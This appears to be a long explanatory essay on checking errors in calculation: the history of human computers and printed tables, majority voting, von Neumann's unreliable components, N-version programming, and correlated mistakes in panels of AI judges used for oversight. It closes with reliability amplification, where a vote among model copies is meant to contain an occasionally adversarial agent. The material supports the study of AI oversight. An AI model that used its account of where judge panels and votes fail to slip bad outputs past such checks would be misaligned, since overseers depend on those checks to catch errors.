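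Smooth errors are more serious. If a computer adds 5 to every cube, the differences don't change. If he uses the wrong formula and tabulates n³ + n², the fourth differences are still zero. Computers in Comrie's office could easily make a mistake of this kind. Astronomers had counted the day from noon until 1925, when they switched to midnight, and the older tables still used noon. Computers had to allow for the 12-hour difference, and despite elaborate warnings they sometimes applied it in the wrong direction. Anyone who did this throughout a table would have shifted every entry by a day and left the table smooth.

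### Sums that should be zero

Statistical work often doesn't produce a smooth table that can be checked by differencing. In 1931 Mary Clem, whose formal education ended with high school, became a human computer in a statistics group at Iowa State College. There she invented the zero check, a sum that must equal zero if the other numbers are correct.

For example, deviations from an average should sum to zero. The average of 4, 7, 9 and 12 is 8, so their deviations are −4, −1, 1 and 4. If a clerk drops the minus sign from −1, the sum is 2 and she knows something is wrong. But if she miscopies the 7 as a 1 before she starts, the average becomes 6.5 and the deviations become −2.5, −5.5, 2.5 and 5.5, which still sum to zero. The check can catch mistakes in the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the clerk began with the right data, and it misses two errors that cancel. Clem thought she noticed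 these zero sums, which others had often overlooked, because she had no training as a mathematician.

The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in 1938 as part of the US government's work relief programme, had a larger version of the same problem. It employed 450 clerks to tabulate exponential, logarithmic, trigonometric and other functions, and Gertrude Blanch directed the mathematics. Such functions allow two strong checks. Differencing works because the tables are smooth, and known equations relate entries in one table to entries in another.

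For example, eˣ multiplied by e⁻ˣ must equal 1. To five decimal places, e to the power 0.5 is 1.64872 and e to the power −0.5 is 0.60653, and their product rounds to 1.00000. If a clerk swaps two digits and writes 1.64827, the product drops to 0.99973. This check can catch some errors that differencing misses. A table of eˣ in which every entry is 0.001 too large would still be smooth, but its entries would fail the multiplication test. However, any check based on a relation between answers misses errors that preserve the relation. If the clerks used values of x that were all 0.01 too large in both tables, every product would still be 1.

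### Comrie's office

Comrie planned calculations in great detail. His staff worked on sheets with 56 numbered lines, and each precept specified what to enter on a line and how to obtain it, such as "line 7 x line 10", usually with a worked example. A packet of about 61 sheets covered a year. A clerk typically filled in one line throughout the packet, handed it back and asked for another job. Sadler thought this bored the more able clerks, and in hindsight he would have taught most of them to do longer pieces of work.

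In 1933 Comrie introduced a commercial accounting machine, made by the National company, that could difference a table automatically. Differencing by hand had been laborious, and a checker could easily add mistakes of his own. *Handling Figures*, a 1936 report in the Post, describes the machine printing several hundred values an hour, each with its differences up to the fifth. The office no longer duplicated its calculations. The article calls repetition "the poorest possible check" because the original mistake is likely to recur. In its example, two navigators who use the same misprinted position of the Sun agree with each other and are both wrong. Differencing the printed column would reveal the misprint at once.

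Comrie didn't rely on differencing alone to check the Moon's position. Computing it meant adding up many contributions that different people had worked out at different times, and Sadler thought this final stage was especially prone to error. Comrie agreed to an independent check and asked A. C. D. Crommelin, a retired astronomer known for his work on Halley's Comet, to calculate the position from scratch at 100-day intervals. An experienced computer needed about six hours for each date.

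Very few of Crommelin's results matched the office's. After many sessions at Crommelin's home, Sadler found that the problem was in Crommelin's check. Crommelin was unfamiliar with the tables of the Moon's motion and had misread their instructions, looked up values wrongly and made many arithmetical mistakes. Even the few results that matched did so by accident. The office's figures were sound, with only minor queries left. The check was independent but much less accurate than the work it was meant to test, so at first it only caused confusion. It eventually proved useful because Sadler had to go through the method in detail to settle each disagreement.

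Comrie also favoured calculations with a built-in check. One of Sadler's early jobs was to fill in the Moon's position for every hour between known positions at midnight and noon. He added small differences one after another, and the twelfth addition had to give the known noon value. This check catches a single wrong addition. But a computer who adds 1 too much at three o'clock and 1 too little at seven will still get the right noon value, even though the entries for three to six o'clock are wrong.

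Sadler used a stronger check in a project on Emden's equation, which describes the inside of a gaseous star. At each point x, the method gave the value at the next point, x + h, and also at the previous point, x − h, where he already had an answer. If the backward value matched his earlier answer, he had good reason to trust the forward one and moved on. Electronic computers later confirmed the results.

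### Copying and printing

Copying could introduce errors into a correct calculation. Comrie reduced copying by putting numbers on punched cards, which machines could read repeatedly. Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie* describes his largest such job, begun in 1928. His staff punched half a million cards to compute the main terms in the Moon's motion up to the year 2000, for less than £1,500, compared with an estimated £6,000 by hand. The Post adds that fast punching proved more accurate than slow copying. A punch operator turned each figure straight into a keystroke, while a copyist read several figures at once and had time to mix them up.

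Wallace Eckert, an American astronomer, took over the US Navy's almanac office in 1940. Columbia University Computing History's *World War II American Air and Nautical Almanacs* describes how printers set the 1941 *Air Almanac*, a navigation guide for pilots, by hand from figures calculated by machine. The first page proofs had 840 errors. The corrected proofs still had 68, because the printers had made mistakes while fixing the earlier ones.

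These counts are among the few that allow an estimate of an error rate. Eckert describes a year's volumes as 730 pages with about 3,000 figures per page. If the 1941 proofs were that long, the printers got roughly one figure in 2,600 wrong. They then made 68 errors in 840 corrections, or about one in twelve. These rates are for typesetting, not arithmetic. Neither Daston nor Sadler gives an error rate per addition or multiplication, so it is hard to say how much of the tables' accuracy came from careful computers and how much from checking.

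From 1942, Eckert printed the almanac directly from the cards, which eliminated typesetting. His staff then punched a new set of cards from the final page proofs, and a machine compared them with the originals. They also took differences of the data up to the sixth order. Nobody reported an error in the finished almanacs, although some editions ran to nearly 200,000 copies. A few errors in the last decimal place could have gone unnoticed, but pilots would probably have found large ones.

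Comrie had disliked checking punched cards by punching them a second time, and preferred to print them out and proofread the list. Eckert's success suggests that repetition works well for copying, where the two operators share only the page they copy from and have no method that both could misapply.

Proofreading gives another rough measure. Sadler recalls a book of factor tables in which Comrie's first reading found about 300 errors, a second independent reading found 20 more, and a third found another 5. If every remaining error had the same chance of being found at each reading, the drop from 300 to 20 would mean that each reading caught about 93% of them, and the third should have found one or two rather than 5. Sadler was giving approximate numbers from memory, so this is only weak evidence that some misprints are harder to see than others and tend to be found last. He wondered how likely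 it was that more than one error remained, and didn't think Comrie had ever tested this.

### Fatigue

Daston describes exhaustion as a constant problem in this work. In 1837, computers rebelled when their employers tried to add an hour of overtime for work on Halley's Comet, protesting that nine to five was already more than enough of such "oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Edwin Dunkin started as a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and worked from eight in the morning until eight at night on his first day, with an hour off for dinner. The director, George Airy, cut the working day from eleven hours to eight that year. Nearly a century later, Philip Cowell told his successor, Comrie, that anyone who worked really hard for five hours could not possibly do more.

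Calculating machines did not solve the problem. The head of accounting at a French railway company thought punch operators could work at most six and a half hours a day, for only fourteen days in a row each month. In 1931 psychologists studied railway clerks who operated calculating machines. Each calculation took sixteen steps, and the clerks had to keep checking the machine and the papers they were copying from. The psychologists concluded that nobody could sustain such attention for long without rest. In laboratory tests that used arithmetic to study fatigue, people's attention fluctuated wildly and their errors increased as they tired.

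Fatigue could make two people's errors less independent. If a computer and an anti-computer both start a month's table in the morning and work down the page, they will be tired when they reach the last entries, so they are more likely to make mistakes in the same entries. In arithmetic this does limited harm, because two tired people will rarely write the same wrong number, and the comparer will notice the difference.

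### What made checking possible

All of these methods depended on fixed rules. Because the precepts specified exactly what belonged on each line, two people could work separately and a third could find the line where their results differed. Judges of a research report rarely have such instructions. If two judges disagree about whether a sample is representative, they may have looked at different evidence or applied different standards, and there may be no single step where either made a mistake.

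Each calculation also had one right answer and many possible wrong ones. When two computers disagreed, at least one had made a mistake, and when they independently reached the same fourteen-figure logarithm, both had almost certainly followed the instructions correctly. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer.

Finally, the answers were related to one another, so a checker could find errors without knowing any of the correct values in advance. For example, the Moon's position on Tuesday constrains its position on Wednesday, and eˣ constrains e⁻ˣ. Research reports contain some relations of this kind, since percentages should add up to 100 and the sample size in the summary should match the one in the table. Checking these takes little effort and is worth doing, but it covers only a few of the 300 claims. Most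 of the others, such as the claim that a survey's questions measured what the researchers wanted to know, have no related answers to check them against.

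## Errors that survived checking in printed tables

Many wrong figures got past these checks and into print. Dionysius Lardner, a science writer and lecturer, collected examples in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), a long article supporting Charles Babbage's attempt to build a machine that would calculate and print tables. Lardner picked forty volumes at random from a private collection of 140 and counted the errors that the publishers had acknowledged in their errata. He found more than 3,700, an average of over 90 per volume.

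Lardner also gave counts for particular works. One reader found over a thousand errors in the first edition of the *Requisite Tables*, a companion volume that sailors used with the *Nautical Almanac*. Recalculating one page of Charles Hutton's multiplication table for the Board of Longitude, the government body behind the Almanac, revealed about forty errors. The astronomer Francis Baily found more than 500 errors in the solar and lunar tables that the Almanac's computers had used for years. Double computation couldn't catch those errors because both computers used the same tables.

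Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, warns that Lardner played up the errors for effect. Lardner's article grew out of a lecture tour of England's northern industrial cities, where the host societies had thought the engine's mathematics too hard for their audiences. He argued that every known error implied many hidden ones, but didn't account for how decades of use gradually rid a table of mistakes. Errata counts are also unreliable because a publisher who keeps checking after publication will admit more errors than one who never looks. The 3,700 total shows that many errors got past the original checks, but not what proportion of entries were wrong. Lardner's individual cases are more useful because they show why the checks failed.

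### Copies of the same mistake

A few years before Lardner wrote, the national survey of Ireland needed accurate logarithms. A comparison of existing tables found the same six errors in several apparently independent ones. A wider search found these errors in thirteen tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six from elsewhere in Europe, and in a Chinese table with no indication of a foreign source. The earliest table to contain them was Vlacq's, published at Gouda in 1628.

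The later tables must have been copied, directly or indirectly, from Vlacq's. If someone computing the entries independently got one in a thousand wrong, the chance of going wrong in the same six places would be one in a billion billion. The tables' agreement was therefore no better evidence than Vlacq's table alone.

One of the six errors spread even to tables that omitted the misprinted digits. In Vlacq's table, two neighbouring logarithms ended in 35875 and 10436, when they should have ended in 35475 and 10836. Lardner thought the 8 and the 4 had come loose during printing and the pressmen had put them back the wrong way round. Later publishers shortened the logarithms to seven figures by dropping the last three digits and rounding. The first ending should have become 35, but 35875 rounds up to 36. The second should have become 11, but 10436 rounds down to 10. At least sixteen seven-figure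 tables therefore had wrong final digits.

Comparing tables reveals only differences, so the survey could find these errors only because Vega's tables and the later editions of Callet's were free of them. Babbage used both when he prepared his own logarithms. His readers compared the proofs with earlier tables six times, and found 32 errors in the last sheets before the printers cast the metal plates. Four more comparisons, made from the plates, found another eight. These checks protected well against misprints, but they would have missed the six shared errors if every earlier table had descended from Vlacq's.

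Some of the Almanac's own computers also copied figures from each other instead of working separately. The comparer then sees two versions of one calculation, and the warning sign is too little disagreement. If two computers work independently and each gets 1% of entries wrong, the comparer should find about 20 mismatches in 1,000 entries, and the chance of finding none is about two in a billion. The same test could expose judges who had conferred, but only if someone knew how often independent judges would disagree.

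### Separate workers who made the same mistake

Lardner's most troubling examples involve people who did work independently. De Prony reportedly found on many occasions that three or more of his computers had made the same error. W. S. Stratford, the Almanac's superintendent, saw this happen more than once.

The best-documented case is the position of the star χ Cephei in an Astronomical Society catalogue. Two people had calculated it separately and agreed on every figure, and Stratford had examined the catalogue without noticing anything wrong. Baily suspected an error because of an inconsistency and recalculated the position, but got the same wrong answer. He then went over the work again and happened to notice that he had made the same mistake as the other two.

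Errors in Michael Taylor's 1792 logarithms suggest how this could happen. A French calculator had been preparing a similar work but gave up on publishing it when he heard about Taylor's. Babbage later bought the manuscript, and a comparison of the two works exposed nineteen errors in Taylor's. Lardner attributed eighteen of them to the person computing the table either forgetting to carry a 1 to the next column or carrying one that wasn't there.

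A clerk who miscopies a digit can write any of nine wrong ones, but each column of an addition either needs a carry or doesn't, so a clerk can get the carry wrong in only one way. Two clerks who get it wrong in the same column will write the same wrong figure. If some additions make this mistake unusually easy, matching errors are much less surprising than the length of the answers would suggest. This may explain the χ Cephei case, but Lardner doesn't say what went wrong there.

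Checking the tangents against the cotangents would not have caught one pair of Taylor's errors. At one angle, the printed logarithms of the tangent and cotangent ended in 6087 and 3913 instead of 5987 and 4013. A tangent multiplied by its cotangent equals 1, so their logarithms must have a fixed sum. Both the wrong and the correct endings add up to 10,000, so the sum would have looked right. The person who calculated the figures for Taylor had probably obtained one by subtracting the other from the fixed sum.

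Differencing should have worked better on six consecutive sines that were all too small by 10. Neighbouring entries there differ by 45, so if the entries on either side were right, the difference would have dropped to 35 at the start of the run and risen to 55 at the end. Either nobody differenced that page or the checker missed the changes.

### Moore's leap year

John Hamilton Moore published *The New Practical Navigator*, a popular handbook for sailors, in 1772. Most of its late editions had a faulty table of the Sun's declination (its angular distance north or south of the celestial equator). Moore had treated 1800 as a leap year, but a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the dates in his table were out by a day.

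Sailors found their latitude by measuring the Sun's height at noon and adjusting for its declination. An error of one minute of arc put their calculated position one nautical mile too far north or south. Around the equinoxes the declination changes by about 24 minutes a day, so a table that was off by a day could misplace a ship by about 24 nautical miles, though in late June or December the same error would make almost no difference.

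The American mathematician Nathaniel Bowditch reported errors of 23 miles in some of Moore's numbers. In the preface to his own 1802 handbook, which Ocean Navigator quotes, he blamed these errors for the loss of two vessels north of Turk's Island, in the West Indies.

Neither differencing nor a second clerk following the same rule would have caught this error. But any sailor in a port of known latitude could have exposed it by measuring the Sun's altitude at noon. Bowditch compared his own declinations with those in the *Nautical Almanac* for 1801 to 1804, because the people who calculated the almanac had used the correct calendar.

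Bowditch was promoting a rival book, so his account calls for some caution. Later writers credited him with correcting more than 8,000 errors in Moore's. In *John Hamilton Moore and Nathaniel Bowditch*, Cotter replies that most of these were trivial and that sailors of the time could tolerate them. He found 27 discrepancies on one page of a table for working out a ship's change of position. Errors in such tables were mostly in the decimals, and Moore had copied some of his from Maskelyne. However, Cotter doesn't address the leap-year mistake. If Bowditch was right about the two ships, that one false assumption did more harm than thousands of wrong decimals, and the number of errors in a table is a poor measure of how dangerous it was.

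### Corrections that needed correcting

The Board of Longitude published tables for correcting observations of the Moon's distance from the stars, along with seven pages of errata listing more than 1,100 errors. Readers then found many mistakes in the errata.

The corrections to Taylor's logarithms also contained errors. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed the nineteen corrections, but gave one of the angles as 4° 18′ 3″ instead of 14° 18′ 3″. The Almanac for 1833 changed this to 14° 18′ 2″, which was also wrong. The 1835 volume was already out when Lardner wrote, so the next chance to correct the angle would be in 1836. Readers could still notice the mistake, because each erratum gave the wrong figures as well as the right ones. Someone who turned to 14° 18′ 2″ to change 3398 to 3298 wouldn't have found 3398 there.

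Even a sound correction may not reach the people who need it. The *Opus Palatinum*, a collection of trigonometric tables from 1596, began with an error that shrank from page to page and disappeared only on page 86. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated all 86 pages and published them in 1607, but by then most copies were out of reach. In 1778 a compiler named Schulze used an uncorrected copy in Berlin and reprinted the whole faulty section. (Lardner gives the gap between 1596 and 1607 as thirteen years, so his article on errors has at least one of its own.)

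### Shanks's digits of π

William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in north-east England, spent much of his spare time calculating π by hand. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014), reconstructs the work. Shanks used a formula that John Machin had discovered in 1706:

π/4 = 4·arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

Each arctangent is the sum of a series, arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, and Shanks worked out 506 terms for arctan(1/5). He published 530 decimal places of π in January 1853, 607 later that year and 707 in 1873. A separate calculation, published in 1854, confirmed the first 500.

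Shanks's value of π is wrong from the 528th place. One term in the first series is 1 divided by 497 × 5⁴⁹⁷. Its digits repeat every 210 places, so to extend it Shanks only had to copy digits he had already worked out. He apparently missed a zero and wrote 00848289… instead of 008048289…, which moved all the later digits one place to the left. The slip is at about the 531st place of that term, but the formula multiplies the series by 16, so the error appears slightly earlier in π.

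Hayes tested this explanation by putting the slip into a modern calculation, which reproduced Shanks's wrong digits up to the 568th place. A second slip, in which Shanks lost five digits from another term, accounts for the next stretch of wrong digits. At least two more errors remain unexplained. Hayes dates all four to March or April 1853, when Shanks was extending his value from 530 places to 607, and thinks they were clerical. Shanks had calculated hundreds of digits correctly before then, and may have made these mistakes because he was hurrying to finish a book.

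Nobody seems to have checked the later digits until D. F. Ferguson did so in the mid-1940s. By then the first wrong digits had been in print for about ninety years, and those that Shanks added in 1873 for about seventy. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had doubts about the work, but Time reported that people had accepted the figures "with unquestioning awe". Even after Ferguson's discovery, some books went on mentioning the 707 places without the correction, according to *Shanks, Ferguson and π*. A likely reason for the delay is that nobody needed those digits. A bad declination table could wreck a ship, but an error in the 528th place of π had no practical consequences to alert anyone.

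Ferguson used a different formula:

π/4 = 3·arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

Ferguson's formula has no series in common with Machin's, so Shanks's missing zero could not have affected Ferguson's calculation. When the two values disagreed, Ferguson rechecked his own work before blaming Shanks, according to the history of mathematics site MacTutor. *A New Approximation to π* (Smith, Wrench and Ferguson, 1947) describes his precautions. He checked each division by multiplying back, and checked the figures again after copying them. He also calculated arctan(5/99) separately, because it must equal the sum of the last two arctangents in his formula. The two results agreed to 710 places.

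Levi Smith and John Wrench returned to Machin's formula. Smith calculated arctan(1/239) from scratch and compared his terms with Shanks's only when the work was nearly finished. Wrench checked and extended Shanks's terms for arctan(1/5), and found the same errors as Ferguson along with some others. Their 808-place value matched all 710 places of Ferguson's. But their printed digits differ from modern values of π in several places. As with Shanks's value, the first error, at the 723rd place, came shortly after the point where independent confirmation stopped.

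### What could expose a judge's error

People found most of these errors by comparing a table with an independent calculation, such as the French manuscript or one that used Ferguson's new formula. Ferguson's mechanical desk calculator made his work easier, but the new formula probably mattered more, because a machine adding up Shanks's miscopied terms would have reproduced his wrong answer.

Some claims in a research report allow a similar comparison. If reviewers accept that a survey measured how willing people were to move house, a researcher can find out a few years later how many respondents moved. This check is slow, but its result doesn't depend on what the reviewers believed.

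An equivalent is harder to find when human judgment is the only evidence, as when people decide whether an argument is convincing. Developers could have judges reach a verdict through different sub-questions, or ask people trained in another field. These judgments may still share an origin, since people in different fields often learn the same statistical habits from the same textbooks. Vlacq's six errors suggest a way to check for this. Developers could give two groups of judges questions with known answers and see whether both groups miss the same ones. If they do, their agreement on other questions should count for less.

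An AI system that learned its standards from human ratings could repeat human errors, much as the seven-figure tables repeated Vlacq's error without containing the digits that caused it. It would be a more independent check, closer to Ferguson's formula, where it could test a claim against something other than human opinion, for example by rerunning an analysis on the original data. For value judgments, there may be nothing of that kind.

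## What repetition and voting can and cannot correct

When there is no outside standard for checking a judgment, several people can still judge separately and vote. In theory, this can turn unreliable judges into an almost perfectly reliable group if their mistakes are mostly independent and each judge is right more often than not on the question at hand. Experiments with computer programs and AI judges suggest that mistakes are often far from independent.

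### How small errors add up

Rare mistakes can spoil most of the answers from a large tree of Hugh's copies, as they can in a simple chain of steps. If ten steps each fail 1% of the time, independently, and any failure spoils the result, the whole judgment fails about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 300 steps, one for each claim in a long research report, it fails 95% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require each step to fail only about once in 6,000 attempts.

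Amplification compounds the problem because each round builds on the answers from the last. If every answer depends on ten from the round before, a model that initially fails on one question in a million will fail about 10% of the time after five rounds and 63% of the time after six. Christiano warned that the failure rate could quickly approach 1, even if it started out exponentially small.

These figures are pessimistic because a single misjudged claim often won't change the verdict on a whole report. They also assume that steps fail independently. If a judge's bad days cause all ten of her steps to fail together, the ten-step judgment fails only 1% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make a long chain of steps more reliable, but they make voting less reliable.

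### Majority voting

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³. With p = 5%, a majority of three is wrong 0.725% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.12%.

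The timing of votes also matters. If three judges vote on each of ten steps, and each judge gets a step wrong 1% of the time, the whole judgment fails about 0.3% of the time. If each judge works through all ten steps alone and they vote only on the final answer, it fails about 2.6% of the time. The labour is the same, but voting at each step stops an early mistake from spoiling later work. However, judges can vote on each step only if they all take the same steps, as human computers with written precepts did.

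In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a yes-or-no question, their answers are independent, and each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above 1/2, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If it is below 1/2, that chance falls toward 0.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
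|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A judge who is usually right can still be usually wrong about particular questions. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions, which each judge gets right 90% of the time, and 10 deceptive ones, which each judge gets right 30% of the time. A single judge will get about 84 questions right, including about 3 of the deceptive ones. The majority vote of a very large jury will be right on all 90 easy questions and wrong on all 10 deceptive ones. The jury scores higher overall but does worse on the deceptive questions, and that loss would outweigh the gain if an AI system under training learned to produce work that raises such questions.

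### When the vote counter also makes mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that someone counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) dropped this assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part sometimes failed, including the parts that corrected errors.

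His basic part was the majority organ, a component that receives three yes-or-no signals and passes on whichever answer is more common. Suppose each organ malfunctions with probability ε. Suppose also that the three signals should all be the same and that each is independently wrong with probability η. The organ's output is then wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

An engineer can build three copies of a machine, send their outputs through a majority organ, and then treat the result as one machine and triple it again. If the organ fails with probability ε = 1% and the original machine is wrong 10% of the time, successive rounds reduce the error to 3.7%, 1.4% and 1.06%, and it settles at about 1.03%. The error can't fall below 1%, because the last organ fails that often even when its inputs are correct. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting makes the errors grow until the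 output is no better than a coin toss.

In a real machine, many parts combine signals that aren't supposed to match, so a vote can't correct their errors. To allow for this, von Neumann's full proof required each part to fail less than 0.73% of the time, although more tripling could relax that limit. His construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for each step added to the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

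Von Neumann proposed multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle carry a signal, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% do, it means no. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction in about 3% of operations, and bundles of 10,000 in about 3 out of every 10 billion. The machine has to keep shuffling the wires within each bundle, because wires that branched from a common source would otherwise carry the same errors into the same vote, and the errors could build up instead of cancelling. The calculation also assumes that each part fails at a constant rate, regardless of its inputs and past behaviour, which von Neumann called "unrealistic".

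The final answer can only be as reliable as the step that combines the judgments. This limit hardly matters for a simple poll of judges, because a computer can count yes-or-no votes almost perfectly. It matters more when a person has to read several written assessments and draw an overall conclusion. If she gets this wrong 5% of the time, the final answer will be wrong about 5% of the time even if every assessment is excellent.

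### What correlated judges are worth

Errors that judges share reduce the value of adding more judges, and a standard formula gives a rough measure of the loss. Suppose n judges' errors all have variance σ² and their average correlation is ρ. The average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

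If the correlation ρ between judges is 0.1, 100 judges are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Adding 900 more raises the equivalent number, m, only to 9.9, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. If ρ is 1, as with tables copied from the same source, any number of judges is equivalent to one.

Judges who never communicate can still make correlated errors. On the test with 90 easy and 10 deceptive questions, each judge is wrong 16% of the time, so two judges would both be wrong on about 2.6% of questions if their errors were independent. They are both wrong on 5.8%, because they tend to fail on the same deceptive questions. The correlation between their errors is about 0.24, so even an unlimited number of such judges is equivalent to only about four independent ones.

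This measure doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Three independent judges who are each 84% accurate would reach 93% by majority, but the unlimited jury on this test can't exceed 90%. The formula can also miss a constant bias. If ten judges all score reports one point too high and their errors are otherwise independent, the correlation is zero and the formula gives a count of ten full judges, even though their average is still about one point too high.

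### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by voting. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority's output. The usual argument for this method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

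Researchers gave students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the 27 finished programs on a million new cases and checked their outputs against an extensively tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 125 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed.

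About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The students mostly named the same parts of the problem as the hardest. They came from two universities, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both.

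Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may catch most random slips and leave mistakes that come from common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, careful checking would reduce errors but make the remaining ones more correlated. In oversight, agreement among careful judges would then be weaker evidence than their individual accuracy suggests.

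Voting would still have helped a great deal. By the researchers' counts, an average program failed on about 702 cases in a million, while at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would have failed together on about 37. Voting among three would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If failures had been independent, at least two would have failed together on only about 1 case in a million, and voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600. A majority vote of all 27 programs would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed on the same case.

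The experiment covered only one small program, and the researchers didn't conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The high cost of writing several versions long limited the method mainly to safety-critical systems. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again now that AI systems can write them cheaply.

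### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge the work of other models, and they can easily combine several judges into a panel. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models could judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The judges could see a reference answer, and the best of them was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more. If its members' mistakes had been independent, it would have reached about 97%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference to the top judges sharing most of their mistakes.

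Discussion didn't help these judges either. Groups of three gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised their answers for up to five rounds. Every group was less accurate than its strongest member working alone. In the most accurate group, discussion reduced accuracy from 87.81% to 87.04%. The researchers think a confident wrong verdict could persuade a model that had been right, since a yes-or-no verdict gives the other models little to examine.

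Larger models show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Statistical methods for weighting votes, including one from crowdsourcing research, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that expected of independent judges on any of four datasets.

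Kohli estimates that human panels do better, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But this comparison probably overstates how well people do, because the test treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. A mistake that most of them shared would have counted as the right answer, so the test can't detect the shared human errors that matter most for scalable oversight.

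The evidence so far suggests that more capable judges are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. The difficulty of the questions does not seem to explain this, because the correlation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how difficult weaker models found each question.

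Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones made the judges' errors more independent, raising the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. A weak judge's errors may be more independent only because it makes more of them. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers, then using those examples to choose a voting method.

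These results fit the argument in *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. People often become competent by studying the same evidence and learning the same methods, which can also lead them to the same mistakes. Untrained people might make more varied errors, but on a technical question they could easily be wrong more than half the time.

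### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a form of voting meant to offset the growth of errors in amplification. Three agents, such as three copies of a model, talk for a while and then each propose an action. Each agent votes on the three proposals and can approve more than one. The procedure picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals.

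Suppose each agent independently has a small probability ε of being adversarial and otherwise behaves well. The chance that two or more are adversarial is about 3ε², and in that case the group probably fails. The chance that exactly one is adversarial is about 3ε. If r is the probability that its proposal then wins, the group's total failure rate is roughly

3rε + 3ε².

If the good agents can't recognise a bad proposal, each proposal wins a third of the time, so r is 1/3 and voting doesn't reduce the error. With ε at 1%, the group still fails about 1% of the time. If r is 10%, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%. If the good agents always recognise one another's proposals, r is zero and the failure rate falls to about 0.03%. In this best case, voting reduces the error from ε to the order of ε².

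That best case could be enough to keep amplification reliable if errors are rare to begin with. Suppose each round of amplification combines ten answers, any one of which can spoil the result, and a perfect three-agent vote follows. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would fail about 1% of the time after amplification and 0.03% after the vote, so each round makes it more reliable. If the agent starts with a 1% failure rate, those figures rise to 9.6% and 2.6%, and each round makes it less reliable. The break-even failure rate is about 0.35%. With r at 10%, a single vote can't offset a tenfold increase in errors, and even two levels of voting, using nine agents, would barely do so.

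Ordinary computers can get the same improvement by running a calculation three times and taking the most common answer. Christiano explained why this is harder with agents who deliberate. A calculation has one correct result, so all the runs that work properly agree, but a question such as "What should the researchers investigate next?" may have many good answers. In his example, each agent picks at random among 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad. Three agents have a 97% chance of picking three different answers, each of which then gets one vote. Asking more agents doesn't help, because the bad answer is as popular as any of the good ones. Unless agents with different good answers can agree on one, the failure rate can't fall below 1%.

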